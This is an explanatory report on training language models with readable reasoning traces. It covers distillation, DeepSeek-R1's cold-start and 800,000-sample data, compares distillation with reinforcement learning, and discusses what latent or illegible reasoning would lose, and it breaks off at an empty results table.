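# Readable reasoning traces as training data: distillation, cold starts and what opaque reasoning would lose

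## What is a reasoning trace, and why might a readable one be worth more?

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model generates while working on a problem, before it gives its final answer. Since late 2024, AI companies have trained what they call reasoning models to write long traces. The traces help the model reach the right answer. Because they are text, developers can also store them, discard bad ones, rewrite them, and train other models on them. Some commentators infer that readable reasoning makes AI systems more capable, even though people usually expect a safety feature to reduce capability. That inference depends on several separate claims that people often conflate.

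### How models produce traces and learn from them

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, usually billions of numbers that are set during training.

A language model predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, a number or a punctuation mark. The essay *reflections on neuralese* describes how the model produces each one. The model turns each token of the text so far into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It converts the last vector into a probability for every possible next token and samples one. Then it appends that token to the text and starts again.

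Chain of thought uses this cycle. Every token the model writes becomes input for the next prediction, so the model can use an intermediate result in a later step that would have been too much for a single pass. As the software developer Armin Ronacher points out, the trace is ordinary text between special markers, which let an interface separate it from the answer.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains an existing model further on example texts. It adjusts the model's parameters so that each token of an example becomes more probable, given the tokens before it.

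Reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards needs no examples of reasoning. The model attempts a problem, and a checker compares its final answer with the known one or runs its code against tests. Training then makes successful attempts more likely. Researchers often report the results as pass@1, the share of single attempts that are correct, averaged over repeated samples.

In rejection sampling, a developer draws several answers to the same question and keeps only those that pass a test. The answers that pass can then serve as SFT examples.

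Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs or output probabilities of another, the teacher. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, describe the version common among openly released reasoning models. The teacher writes traces, the developer may filter them with answer checks or unit tests, and the student then trains on them with plain supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The datasets range from about ten thousand examples to more than a million.

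A cold start is a round of SFT on example traces before RL, which sets the form of reasoning that RL starts from. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used thousands of such examples for its R1 model.

### What the student learns to predict

Let $x$ be the question, $r$ the trace and $a$ the answer. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, treat the trace and the answer as one target string, $[r; a]$. The probability that a model generates a given string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. Taking the negative logarithm turns that product into a sum, and *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) derives the SFT loss in just this way. Split at the point where the trace ends, the loss is

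$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|r|}\log \pi_\theta(r_t \mid x, r_{<t}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{|a|}\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid x, r, a_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to a token, and $r_{<t}$ is the part of the trace before token $t$. Training lowers $\mathcal{L}$. A small sum shows which tokens count:

| Part | Text | Does it count toward the loss? |
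|---|---|---|
| Question $x$ | What is 47 + 38? | No, it is context only |
| Trace $r$ | 7 + 8 = 15, write 5, carry 1. 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. | Yes, every token |
| Answer $a$ | 85 | Yes, given the question and the trace |

If every number, word and sign is one token, the trace contributes 20 terms to the loss and the answer contributes one. For the token "15", the student has the question and "7 + 8 =" as context, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to "15". That is about 0.69 if the probability is one half and 0.11 if it is nine tenths. A student trained on the answer alone is not shown the first sum, so it has to get from the question to "85" in one step, with no mention of a carry in its training data.

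Real training pipelines may discard or shorten some traces. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two variants trained from the same data. The variant that answers directly was trained without the traces. For the "thinking" variant, only the last reply and its trace counted toward the loss, with the earlier conversation as context. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) notes that training may also cut a trace off at a maximum length, typically 16,000 or 32,000 tokens.

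The formula has no term for a human reader, so it applies equally to a clear trace and a garbled one, as long as both consist of tokens. Yu and colleagues write that training on long traces compels a model to internalise the causal structure of a problem, but this is an interpretation, since the loss measures only how probable the example text is. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether readable text makes better training data.

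### History: learning from machine-written reasoning, 2022 to 2024

Training on machine-written traces predates reasoning models. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) began with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and ten worked examples. The model wrote a rationale and an answer for each of 9,741 commonsense questions. The researchers kept the rationales that ended in the correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process with the improved model until its scores levelled off. When the model failed a question, they gave it the correct answer as a hint, collected a rationale that led to that answer, and removed the hint from the training example. The final model scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, 12.5 points more than a version fine-tuned to give answers directly and close to the 73.0% scored by a model thirty times larger. The filter amounts to rejection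 sampling with one draw per question, and it checked only the answers, so nobody had to read the rationales.

STaR's gain could come from training on rationales or from the finished model writing one before each test answer. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) isolated the effect of training. The researchers prompted PaLM, a Google model of 540 billion parameters, for labels and rationales. They then trained small T5 models to produce both as separate tasks, with the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}$, but had them give only the label at test time. On e-SNLI, a benchmark about whether one sentence follows from another, a student of 220 million parameters needed 12.5% of the data to beat ordinary fine-tuning on all of it. On one benchmark, a student of 770 million parameters trained on 80% of the data outscored PaLM. *O1 Replication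 Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, November 2024) applied distillation to OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. OpenAI restricted access to o1's own traces, so the researchers had to prompt it for written-out reasoning. They fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model on tens of thousands of the resulting long solutions. It solved 13 of 30 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, against 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini. The one-problem lead over o1-preview is too small to call a win, and the comparison lacks a student trained on bare answers.

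### Readable, illegible, hidden and latent reasoning

A readable trace, like the one for the sum above, is one that a person can follow, in ordinary language and notation. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) reviews the different ways researchers test for this. Some ask people to judge the trace, some ask an AI judge to look for meaningless text, and others measure whether a weaker model can catch a bad answer.

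An illegible trace consists of ordinary tokens that a person cannot follow. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* examined 14 models and found that three of them (R1, R1-Zero and QwQ) often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their traces, though their final answers were coherent. The traces of Anthropic's Claude models were notably more legible.

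A hidden trace is text that the developer withholds from users, often showing them a summary instead. Roytburg and colleagues left GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash out of their comparison for this reason. A hidden trace may be clear to its developer or it may be gibberish, since "hidden" describes only who has access to it.

In latent reasoning, a model passes vectors from one step to the next instead of writing text. This is popularly called neuralese, which *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, an essay from the research group Aether, defines as reasoning in "long opaque chains of recurrence". Its attraction is bandwidth, since a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 17 bits, roughly the size of a single number inside the model, while each internal vector holds thousands of numbers. *worries about latent reasoning in llms* imagines an engineer with the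 same motive, who doubts that human-readable text is the most efficient medium for thought.

Opaque reasoning is the umbrella term for illegible traces and latent reasoning. For a developer who wants training data, the cases differ as follows:

| Kind | Medium | Can the developer follow it? | Can the developer use it as SFT text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Tokens | Yes | Yes |
| Illegible | Tokens | No, or only in part | Yes |
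| Hidden | Tokens | Yes, if the text is legible | Yes, but outsiders cannot |
| Latent | Vectors | Not by reading | No, there are no tokens to copy |

### The surplus argument in five claims

An alignment tax is the capability that developers lose by building a model in the safer way, which here means keeping its reasoning readable. A capability surplus is the reverse, where the readable model is more capable than the opaque one that the same developer could have built. The comparison should be with that opaque model rather than with a model that does no reasoning. This choice of baseline matters because visible reasoning arrived almost by accident, as *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* recounts. Models improved by thinking for longer, which happened to require text.

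This report assembles the argument that readable traces have extra value from separate claims by different people, some of them sceptics. A reader commenting under *13 Arguments* comes closest to stating it in full, and suggests that chain of thought may be a "capability lever as well as an alignment lever". The commenter imagines a model that reviews its own trace, inserts a remark where it went wrong and continues from the altered text. The developer then trains on the new trace only if the result improves. The commenter admits that the details are likely to be wrong. The commenter also cites the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who observes that a legible trace is a capability gain for the user. A user who can see the model's misunderstanding can fix the prompt, but this benefit doesn't depend on anyone training on the trace.

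Broken into steps, the training argument runs:

1. A trace teaches more than an answer. Hsieh and colleagues argue this directly: a rationale contains task knowledge that a small model would otherwise need many labelled examples to pick up. The survey by Yu and colleagues cites several later studies in which models fine-tuned without traces did substantially worse or generalised poorly.

2. Being able to read a trace lets people improve it. The "capability lever" comment makes a version of this claim, although there the editor is a model. *13 Arguments* adds that developers value visible traces for debugging, and that OpenAI's deliberative alignment, a safety-training method, depends on training models on distilled traces. Automatic answer checks like STaR's do not support this claim, because they work without anyone reading.

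3. Its readability to humans is what makes a trace useful. This premise comes into print mostly through its critics. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, describe it as a common but often implicit assumption, and set out to test it.

4. The gain exceeds the cost of keeping reasoning readable. This is a claim about quantities, and neither the comment nor the essay puts a figure on either side. *13 Arguments* is doubtful about the politics too: its author thinks that companies would be unlikely to pay for readable traces for long if latent models proved much more capable.

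5. Opaque reasoning would lose the benefit. A comment in the discussion of *There might be a canary for chain of thought illegibility* observes that one model can today pick up another's trace and write the answer from it, and that users can even staple together traces from several models. A full move to neuralese or a specialised encoding would probably end this. The author of *13 Arguments* is less sure about the related loss of self-correction, and expects that latent models could eventually develop ways to reflect on their own reasoning, though perhaps with more difficulty.

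Some evidence already supports treating the third claim separately from the first. Roytburg and colleagues gave two small models progressively longer openings of traces from 12 reasoning models and measured how often the small models then reached the correct answer. R1's traces ranked third by this measure, although they are often illegible to people. The traces of GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12, ranked eleventh. This suggests that a text can help another model without being easy for a person to follow. However, the small models were only given the traces in a prompt, so the result does not show what a student would learn from training on them.

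The meaning of the fifth claim also depends on the kind of opacity. SFT can train on any string of tokens, so if illegible traces teach as well as readable ones, a developer whose model's traces become illegible loses only what people could have added by reading and editing them. With latent reasoning, there is no $r$ on which to compute the loss, so the developer must either find a way to train on vectors or have the model write a trace.

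## How did DeepSeek-R1 turn one model's traces into training data for others?

DeepSeek's work on R1 put much of the surplus argument into practice. The company generated traces with one model, filtered and rewrote them, and used the results to train R1 and six smaller models. It described the process in *DeepSeek-R1*, released in January 2025 and later expanded with long appendices about the data. Nature published a peer-reviewed version on September 17, 2025. Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the paper for Nature and is also testing whether traces need to make sense to people, told Science News that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*).

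Outsiders still cannot inspect the traces because DeepSeek published the trained models and the procedure but not the training data, as Marjanović, Patel and colleagues note in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025). In the expanded version of its paper, DeepSeek promises to release the data publicly but gives "xxx" as a placeholder for the web address. What follows therefore relies mostly on the company's own account.

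### Raw traces from reinforcement learning

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model that has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The company trained it by RL alone, with no example traces, and named the result R1-Zero. The model wrote several attempts at each question. An attempt earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting the reasoning between two markers.

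The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), judges each attempt against the others in its group. If the $G$ attempts at a question earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, then attempt $i$ has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and gets four right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable, while limiting the size of each update. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025) explain in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* that comparing attempts removes the need for a second model to estimate how well an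 attempt is going, which saves a good deal of memory.

None of these rewards depended on readability, so a correct answer earned the same reward whether the trace was clear or a confusing mix of English and Chinese. During training, R1-Zero's pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent in its traces. DeepSeek also found that the traces were hard to read and mixed languages. By early 2025, the company had a strong reasoning model whose traces it did not want to show to users.

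### From raw traces to a cold start

*DeepSeek-R1* describes how the company turned this output into cold-start examples. DeepSeek gathered thousands of varied reasoning questions and had R1-Zero attempt each one several times at a temperature of 1.0. This fairly high setting makes the model pick less probable tokens more often, so its attempts vary more. Software then discarded attempts with wrong answers. For mathematics, DeepSeek used sympy, a symbolic algebra program that can recognise two differently written expressions as equal. Further rules removed traces that repeated themselves or mixed languages.

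Programming problems needed more preparation because the contest websites do not publish their tests. DeepSeek collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, and had an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs that generate test inputs. DeepSeek then used correct submissions to remove invalid tests, and kept the tests that incorrect submissions failed. All of this work was for checking answers, so it would have been just as necessary if nobody could read the traces.

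The next step, rewriting, did require people to read the traces. Human annotators converted traces into a more natural, conversational style. DeepSeek then gave a language model these rewrites as examples and had it rewrite more traces, and people checked the output. DeepSeek also used DeepSeek-V3, its general-purpose chat model, to tidy the reasoning and translate it into the language of the question. R1-Zero ended its attempts with only an answer, so V3 wrote a short worked solution from each trace, with instructions to add no reasoning of its own.

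DeepSeek preferred first-person traces that begin by making sense of the problem and go on to detailed reasoning, with reflection and checking. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid first-person pronouns, whereas R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek concedes that users may trust this voice more than they should, and attributes the vivid style mainly to its own engineering rather than to any human-like intelligence in the model.

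DeepSeek says the finished set contained "thousands" of examples but gives no exact number. In its January 2025 account, it also mentions other sources, such as prompting models directly for long answers with reflection and verification. Marjanović and colleagues conclude that the set's exact composition remains unknown, so readers cannot tell what share began as R1-Zero traces or how heavily the editors changed them.

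### The 800,000-sample set

DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on the cold-start examples and then ran RL again, this time with a small extra reward for keeping to one language. Once the gains levelled off, it used the resulting model to produce a much larger dataset by rejection sampling, keeping only traces that reached a correct answer. Where a simple rule could not check the answer, V3 compared it with a reference answer. The output was still "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read", so DeepSeek also dropped traces that contained mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, which left about 600,000 reasoning samples. The company does not mention anyone rewriting these by hand, as its annotators had done for the cold start.

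Another 200,000 or so samples covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and came largely from the data and methods behind V3. For some of these tasks, DeepSeek prompted V3 to write a trace before answering, but it included none for a simple greeting. It asked for traces that began by working out who the user was and what they needed, in short paragraphs with a conversational tone and no formatting. Human annotators checked the output for accuracy. DeepSeek reports that these artificial traces helped the model interpret requests more precisely, particularly those with constraints on format, but it gives no figures.

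The expanded paper breaks the set down by domain. The last two columns follow from multiplying the number of samples by their average length:

| Domain | Samples | Average tokens | Total tokens (billions) | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 2.41 | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 1.57 | 36% |
| Other science and technology | 10,124 | 4,929 | 0.05 | 1% |
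| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 0.03 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 0.25 | 6% |
| All | 804,745 | 5,355 | 4.31 | 100% |

Mathematics and code make up three quarters of the samples but 92% of the text. If the loss is summed over tokens, nearly all of the training for a student model on this dataset comes from long solutions to problems with checkable answers. The method was therefore most likely to succeed on mathematics and programming tests, which are most of the tests DeepSeek reports for the students.

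R1 itself learned from the same set. DeepSeek fine-tuned the original V3-Base on the 800,000 samples for about two passes, then ran another round of RL that covered helpfulness and safety as well as reasoning. The smaller models are usually described as "distilled from R1", which is slightly loose, because their reasoning traces came from an earlier model, produced by the first round of RL after the cold start. The released R1 was in effect another student of that earlier model, with further RL.

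### Six students

DeepSeek then fine-tuned six openly available models on the set, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. It trained each model for two or three passes through the data in batches of 64 samples, which comes to roughly 25,000 to 38,000 updates. DeepSeek applied no RL to these models because it wanted to show the effect of distillation alone, although it expected that RL would improve them further.

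The table shows pass@1 in percent, as DeepSeek measured it around the time of release. MATH-500 contains 500 competition math problems, GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming contest problems. The last four rows are for comparison.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
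| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 16.0 | 78.3 | 65.0 | 38.9 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 63.6 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 53.8 |
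| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student reached about 90% of R1's score on AIME with 5% as many parameters. The student mainly reduces memory use rather than computation, since it uses all 32 billion parameters for each token and R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters. A student with 1.5 billion parameters solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o, a leading commercial model from the previous year that does not write long traces.

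DeepSeek overstates some of these results. *DeepSeek-R1* calls the 1.5-billion-parameter student superior to the best closed-source models, but this is true only on the two mathematics tests and against models without long reasoning. The student scored 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, against 65.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about half of GPT-4o's score on LiveCodeBench. The January 2025 version also says the 7-billion-parameter student beat GPT-4o "across the board", although GPT-4o scored slightly higher on GPQA Diamond. Long traces can teach a very small student how to work through a problem, but it may still lack the scientific knowledge the problem requires.

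The starting model mattered too. Llama-70B, with five times the parameters of Qwen-14B, did no better on AIME after the same training, and Qwen-7B beat the slightly larger Llama-8B on both mathematics tests. The two smallest Qwen students started from versions of Qwen specialised in mathematics. The results table omits the starting models' own scores, so readers cannot tell from it how many points each student gained from the traces.

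### Distillation against reinforcement learning at 32 billion parameters

If RL could produce R1-Zero without a teacher, a smaller model might not need a teacher either. DeepSeek tested this on Qwen2.5-32B, the base model of its 32-billion-parameter student. It trained the model by RL on mathematics, code and science questions for more than 10,000 steps. Each step covered 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, so the model made over five million attempts in all. The next table compares it with the distilled student, again in percent:

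| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, majority of 64 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL alone | 47.0 | 60.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation alone | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Difference | 25.6 | 23.3 | 2.7 | 7.1 | 17.0 |

For the second column, DeepSeek drew 64 answers to each problem and took the most common one. This reduces the effect of occasional mistakes, but the gap between the models hardly shrank. On AIME's 30 problems, the distilled student's most common answer was right 25 times and the RL-trained model's 18 times. Greater consistency therefore doesn't fully explain the student's lead. It could usually solve problems on which the other model's most common answer was wrong.

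DeepSeek concludes that the reasoning patterns discovered by larger base models are crucial. Judging by the GRPO formula, this may be because a model can only reinforce what it already writes occasionally. If all 16 attempts at a question fail, they earn the same reward for correctness, so none stands out as a solution to imitate. A distilled student instead receives complete solutions from a much stronger model, including some that it might not have reached in millions of its own attempts.

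The company's early experiments mostly fit this explanation. RL on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters made their answers longer and more repetitive but brought no meaningful gains on AIME, while models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters did improve. But DeepSeek also reports that Qwen2-Math-7B scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 RL updates, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek chose this model because it came out in August 2024, before OpenAI's o1, and so could not have learned long reasoning from published traces. Because the model specialises in mathematics, it may have produced enough correct attempts for RL to reinforce, which would mean that prior knowledge matters as well as size.

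RL later took the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, well past 47.0%. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate the work, lists a later RL method called VAPO that reached 60.4% on AIME 2024, closing about half of the gap. The survey also confirms DeepSeek's expectation about combining distillation with RL. Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview, which was trained with RL starting from the distilled 32-billion-parameter student, scored 79.7%, almost exactly R1's own result.

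More recently, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a Qwen2.5-32B model trained with an RL method called DAPO outscored the R1-distilled model on three mathematics benchmarks, averaging 93.6% to its 91.4%. A third model, trained with a simpler RL recipe, averaged 85.1%, possibly because its training questions were too easy. The two-point lead is weak evidence for RL, because all the scores are close to the ceiling and the distilled model scored four points lower on MATH-500 in this test than in DeepSeek's. Still, the ranking of the two methods clearly depends on the RL recipe and the difficulty of the test.

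The more serious problem for the surplus argument is that the two runs began from unequal sources of reasoning. The teacher's traces originally came from RL on a model with 671 billion parameters, while the comparison model had 32 billion and had to discover its reasoning through its own RL. The result is good evidence that a strong model's traces can improve a weaker one, but it doesn't show much about readability, because the comparison model also wrote its reasoning as text, and nobody tested what another student would have learned from that text.

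### What the traces cost

DeepSeek published its computing costs in the expanded paper, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour for each H800, the Nvidia processor it used. Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 of these processors, or 101,000 GPU hours, and cost $202,000. Creating the SFT data took 5,000 GPU hours ($10,000), and training R1 took another 41,000 ($82,000). The total of $294,000 received wide attention when the Nature version came out, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* shows.

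On these figures, making the data cost a twentieth as much as training R1-Zero. Even if all of the $10,000 went into the 800,000-sample set, each sample cost little more than a cent and took 22 seconds of one GPU's time. That is a low price for a worked solution of several pages, but it excludes the cost of developing the model that wrote it. DeepSeek first needed R1-Zero to supply the cold start, and then a further round of RL, which is part of R1's 41,000 GPU hours, to produce that model. All of this depended on V3-Base, whose pre-training took 2.788 million GPU hours according to Wang and Kantarcioglu, about 19 times the total in the cost table.

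The table also omits the students' own training, the long RL run on Qwen2.5-32B, the unsuccessful early trials and the annotators' wages. Leaving out the wages is unfortunate here because the annotators did the part of the work that depended on readable text. DeepSeek calls distillation economical and says that RL on small models requires enormous computational power, but without figures for the students' training and the RL run, nobody can check how much cheaper distillation was for a 32-billion-parameter model.

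Other details make that claim plausible. A student trains on between 9 and 13 billion tokens over two or three passes. Fine-tuning can process all the tokens of an existing text in parallel, whereas in RL the model must generate each of its five million attempts one token at a time before learning from them. A developer can also reuse the dataset for any number of students, as DeepSeek did for six, and pay for the teacher only once.

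### Why did DeepSeek want readable traces?

The two versions of *DeepSeek-R1* explain the cold start differently. In the January 2025 version, DeepSeek said it wanted to avoid an unstable early phase of RL and to produce output that people could read. It also listed "potential" as an advantage of the cold start, and wrote that using human priors, meaning people's ideas of what good reasoning looks like, to design the pattern of the examples had led to better performance than R1-Zero's. This comes close to claiming a capability surplus, because DeepSeek's view at the time was that people had improved the traces and the model had become more capable as a result.

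In its later account of how it built the data, DeepSeek calls the motivation "primarily product-driven", with an emphasis on user experience. It says that users find reasoning more engaging when it resembles first-person thought, and that text that switches between languages confuses them. DeepSeek also says that R1-Zero's raw traces may have potential beyond the limits of current human priors. Editing a trace until it looks like good human reasoning might therefore remove something useful that people do not recognise. Marjanović and colleagues also interpret the cold start as a way to fix R1-Zero's poor readability and language switching while keeping its strong performance.

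The later explanation deserves more weight because it appears beside a detailed description of the editing, and the edits described are mostly about presentation, such as changing "we" to "I". Both explanations could still be true, since DeepSeek could have edited the traces for its users and found that the model also improved. R1 outscored R1-Zero on AIME 2024, but by then it had also been through a second round of SFT on 800,000 samples and more RL, so we can't tell from the final scores how much the edited examples contributed.

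### The missing comparison

All six students learned from text that had passed the readability filters, and DeepSeek trained none on unedited R1-Zero traces, so the students' high scores don't show whether readability was essential or irrelevant. DeepSeek could have tested this with a fairly simple experiment, training two copies of Qwen2.5-32B on the same set of questions that R1-Zero had answered correctly, one with the raw traces and one with the rewritten versions. Any difference between the two students would then be due to the editing.

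DeepSeek discarded correct traces that mixed languages or ran to long paragraphs. This changed which problems and methods remained in the dataset, as well as how the text looked. Messy traces may come more often from hard problems, in which case filtering also made the remaining problems easier on average. DeepSeek does not report how many correct traces it discarded, so the size of this effect is unknown.

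Training on readable data did not guarantee a readable model either. R1's own traces are often illegible, even though DeepSeek fine-tuned it on the filtered set. The final round of RL, after that fine-tuning, may have made them less readable. The students did not go through that round, so their training text was probably cleaner than what the released R1 writes, and results from R1's later outputs may not apply to the students.

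### Models built the same way since

Other developers soon adopted the method. Hariri and colleagues list open reproductions of R1 that use published collections of traces. They also list Phi-4-reasoning, which Microsoft trained on curated traces and which has a sister model with added RL. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) compares its own distilled model with several from 2025. DeepSeek distilled an updated R1 into an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Nvidia used the same teacher for OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, with 30 million examples, almost forty times as many as in DeepSeek's original set. OpenThoughts3-7B was trained with SFT alone on 1.2 million public traces, while AM-Thinking-v1 combined 2.9 million distilled examples with RL.

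The French company Mistral followed a similar recipe for the reasoning versions of its Ministral 3 models. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), it collected traces from mathematics, coding, dialogue and other areas, removed those with poor formatting, excessive repetition or unwanted language switching, fine-tuned the models on the rest, and then applied RL. DeepSeek had used nearly the same filters a year earlier. After plain SFT on traces, the smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, was long-winded, repeated itself and sometimes never stopped writing. Mistral solved this by training it to match the output probabilities of a larger model, Magistral Small 1.2. This form of distillation gives the student more information per token than the text alone, but it requires the teacher's probabilities, which a published trace does not include.

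Public datasets of traces have also grown. *SoFT* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning methods, cites collections of about a million traces each from the Chinese models GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.5, some labelled "cleaned". Researchers also still study DeepSeek's original student models. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (November 2026) included the 7-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions among the 16 models in its reasoning test.

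## How much more does a student learn from a full trace than from an answer or a summary?

DeepSeek's students all learned from complete traces, so their scores do not show how well a shorter text would have worked. The surplus argument depends on that comparison, because its first claim is that a trace teaches more than an answer. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have since compared students that saw different amounts of a teacher's working.

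### What the extra text contains

A full trace gives the student far more to predict. *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) built training sets with and without traces from the same 283,000 or so questions. For the smallest student, the set with full traces contained 635 million tokens that counted toward the loss (roughly 2,200 per question), while the set with answers alone contained 25 million (roughly 90 per question). By comparison, RL with verifiable rewards gives the model one reward per attempt, however long the attempt is.

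Much of the extra text in a full trace records work that the final answer leaves out, including abandoned attempts and corrections. Suppose a trace for 47 + 38 contains "7 + 8 = 14, no, 15". SFT raises the probability of "no" after the wrong sum, so the student becomes more likely to correct such a slip. A clean solution has no correction to imitate. But training on the trace also makes "14" slightly more probable, so the student learns some of the teacher's mistakes too.

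Most of the useful training signal seems to be in the trace itself. In *Distilling the Essence*, Chen, Kothapalli and colleagues varied which parts of each example the student trained on. They found that training on the trace alone can be enough if the trace also includes the information in the question and the answer.

More tokens do not guarantee more learning, and training loss is a poor measure of how much a student has learned. In *Compress-Distill*, a student with 9 billion parameters had a lower final loss when trained on answers alone (0.289) than on full traces (0.314), because short answers are easier to predict, but the model trained on answers was much less accurate on the tests.

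### OpenAI's comparison of exact traces with summaries

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, 2026, describes an internal study of how cyber capabilities pass from one model to another. The teacher worked on coding and defensive cybersecurity tasks, and every training run started from the same pretrained model. OpenAI hides its models' traces, so anyone who trains on their output normally has only the final responses, summaries of the reasoning and records of tool use. Baseline students trained on this material, while other students had access to the teacher's exact traces.

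The fullest press account, OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, reports that the students with exact traces usually did better after SFT. After further training, they were ahead only at the highest inference budget OpenAI tested, and the students trained on summaries did better at lower budgets. An inference budget is the amount of computation a model may spend on answering, which for a reasoning model largely determines how much it can write.

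Shorter accounts make the traces look more valuable. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* says the traces' advantage on cybersecurity benchmarks persisted at higher budgets after RL, but omits the reversal at lower budgets. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, doesn't mention budgets and reports that exact traces came out ahead after SFT and "lightweight" RL. None of the three accounts gives scores, so readers can't tell how large the differences were.

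OpenAI has a commercial interest in the finding that traces are valuable. It withholds them from paying customers and has accused DeepSeek and people linked to Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, of trying to copy its models. According to OKDIARIO, the company takes the study as a sign that protecting traces can limit the spread of offensive cyber skills. The reversal at lower budgets weakens the case for protecting traces. Because OpenAI reported that reversal against its own interest, it is easier to believe than the overall conclusion.

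The baseline also showed the student much of the teacher's working. On a coding task, a record of tool interactions can show which files the teacher opened, which commands it ran and what went wrong, and the summaries outline its reasoning. The study therefore tests whether the exact wording of the reasoning adds anything to an already detailed record. The gap between a full trace and a bare answer could be much wider.

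### What a shortened trace loses

*Compress-Distill* measures both gaps. Griot and colleagues had two teachers, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B and OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss-120B, answer questions in mathematics, science, medicine and everyday reasoning. Rejection sampling left about 283,000 correct traces from Qwen and 282,000 from gpt-oss.

Two other models, Llama-3.3-70B and Ministral-3-14B, then each shortened every trace. Both were told to preserve the essential logical steps, the key insights and the final answer. Llama reduced the Qwen traces to 14% of their original length on average, and Ministral to 9%. The gpt-oss traces were about half as long to begin with, and Llama reduced them to 21% and Ministral to 15%.

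The researchers trained four students, with between 0.8 and 20 billion parameters, for one pass through each dataset. They used ordinary fine-tuning and, for three of the students, also LoRA, a cheaper method that leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small set of added ones. The table shows overall test accuracy in percent for the LoRA students, with traces from the Qwen teacher:

| Student | Answer only | Compressed by Ministral | Compressed by Llama | Full trace |
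|---|---|---|---|---|
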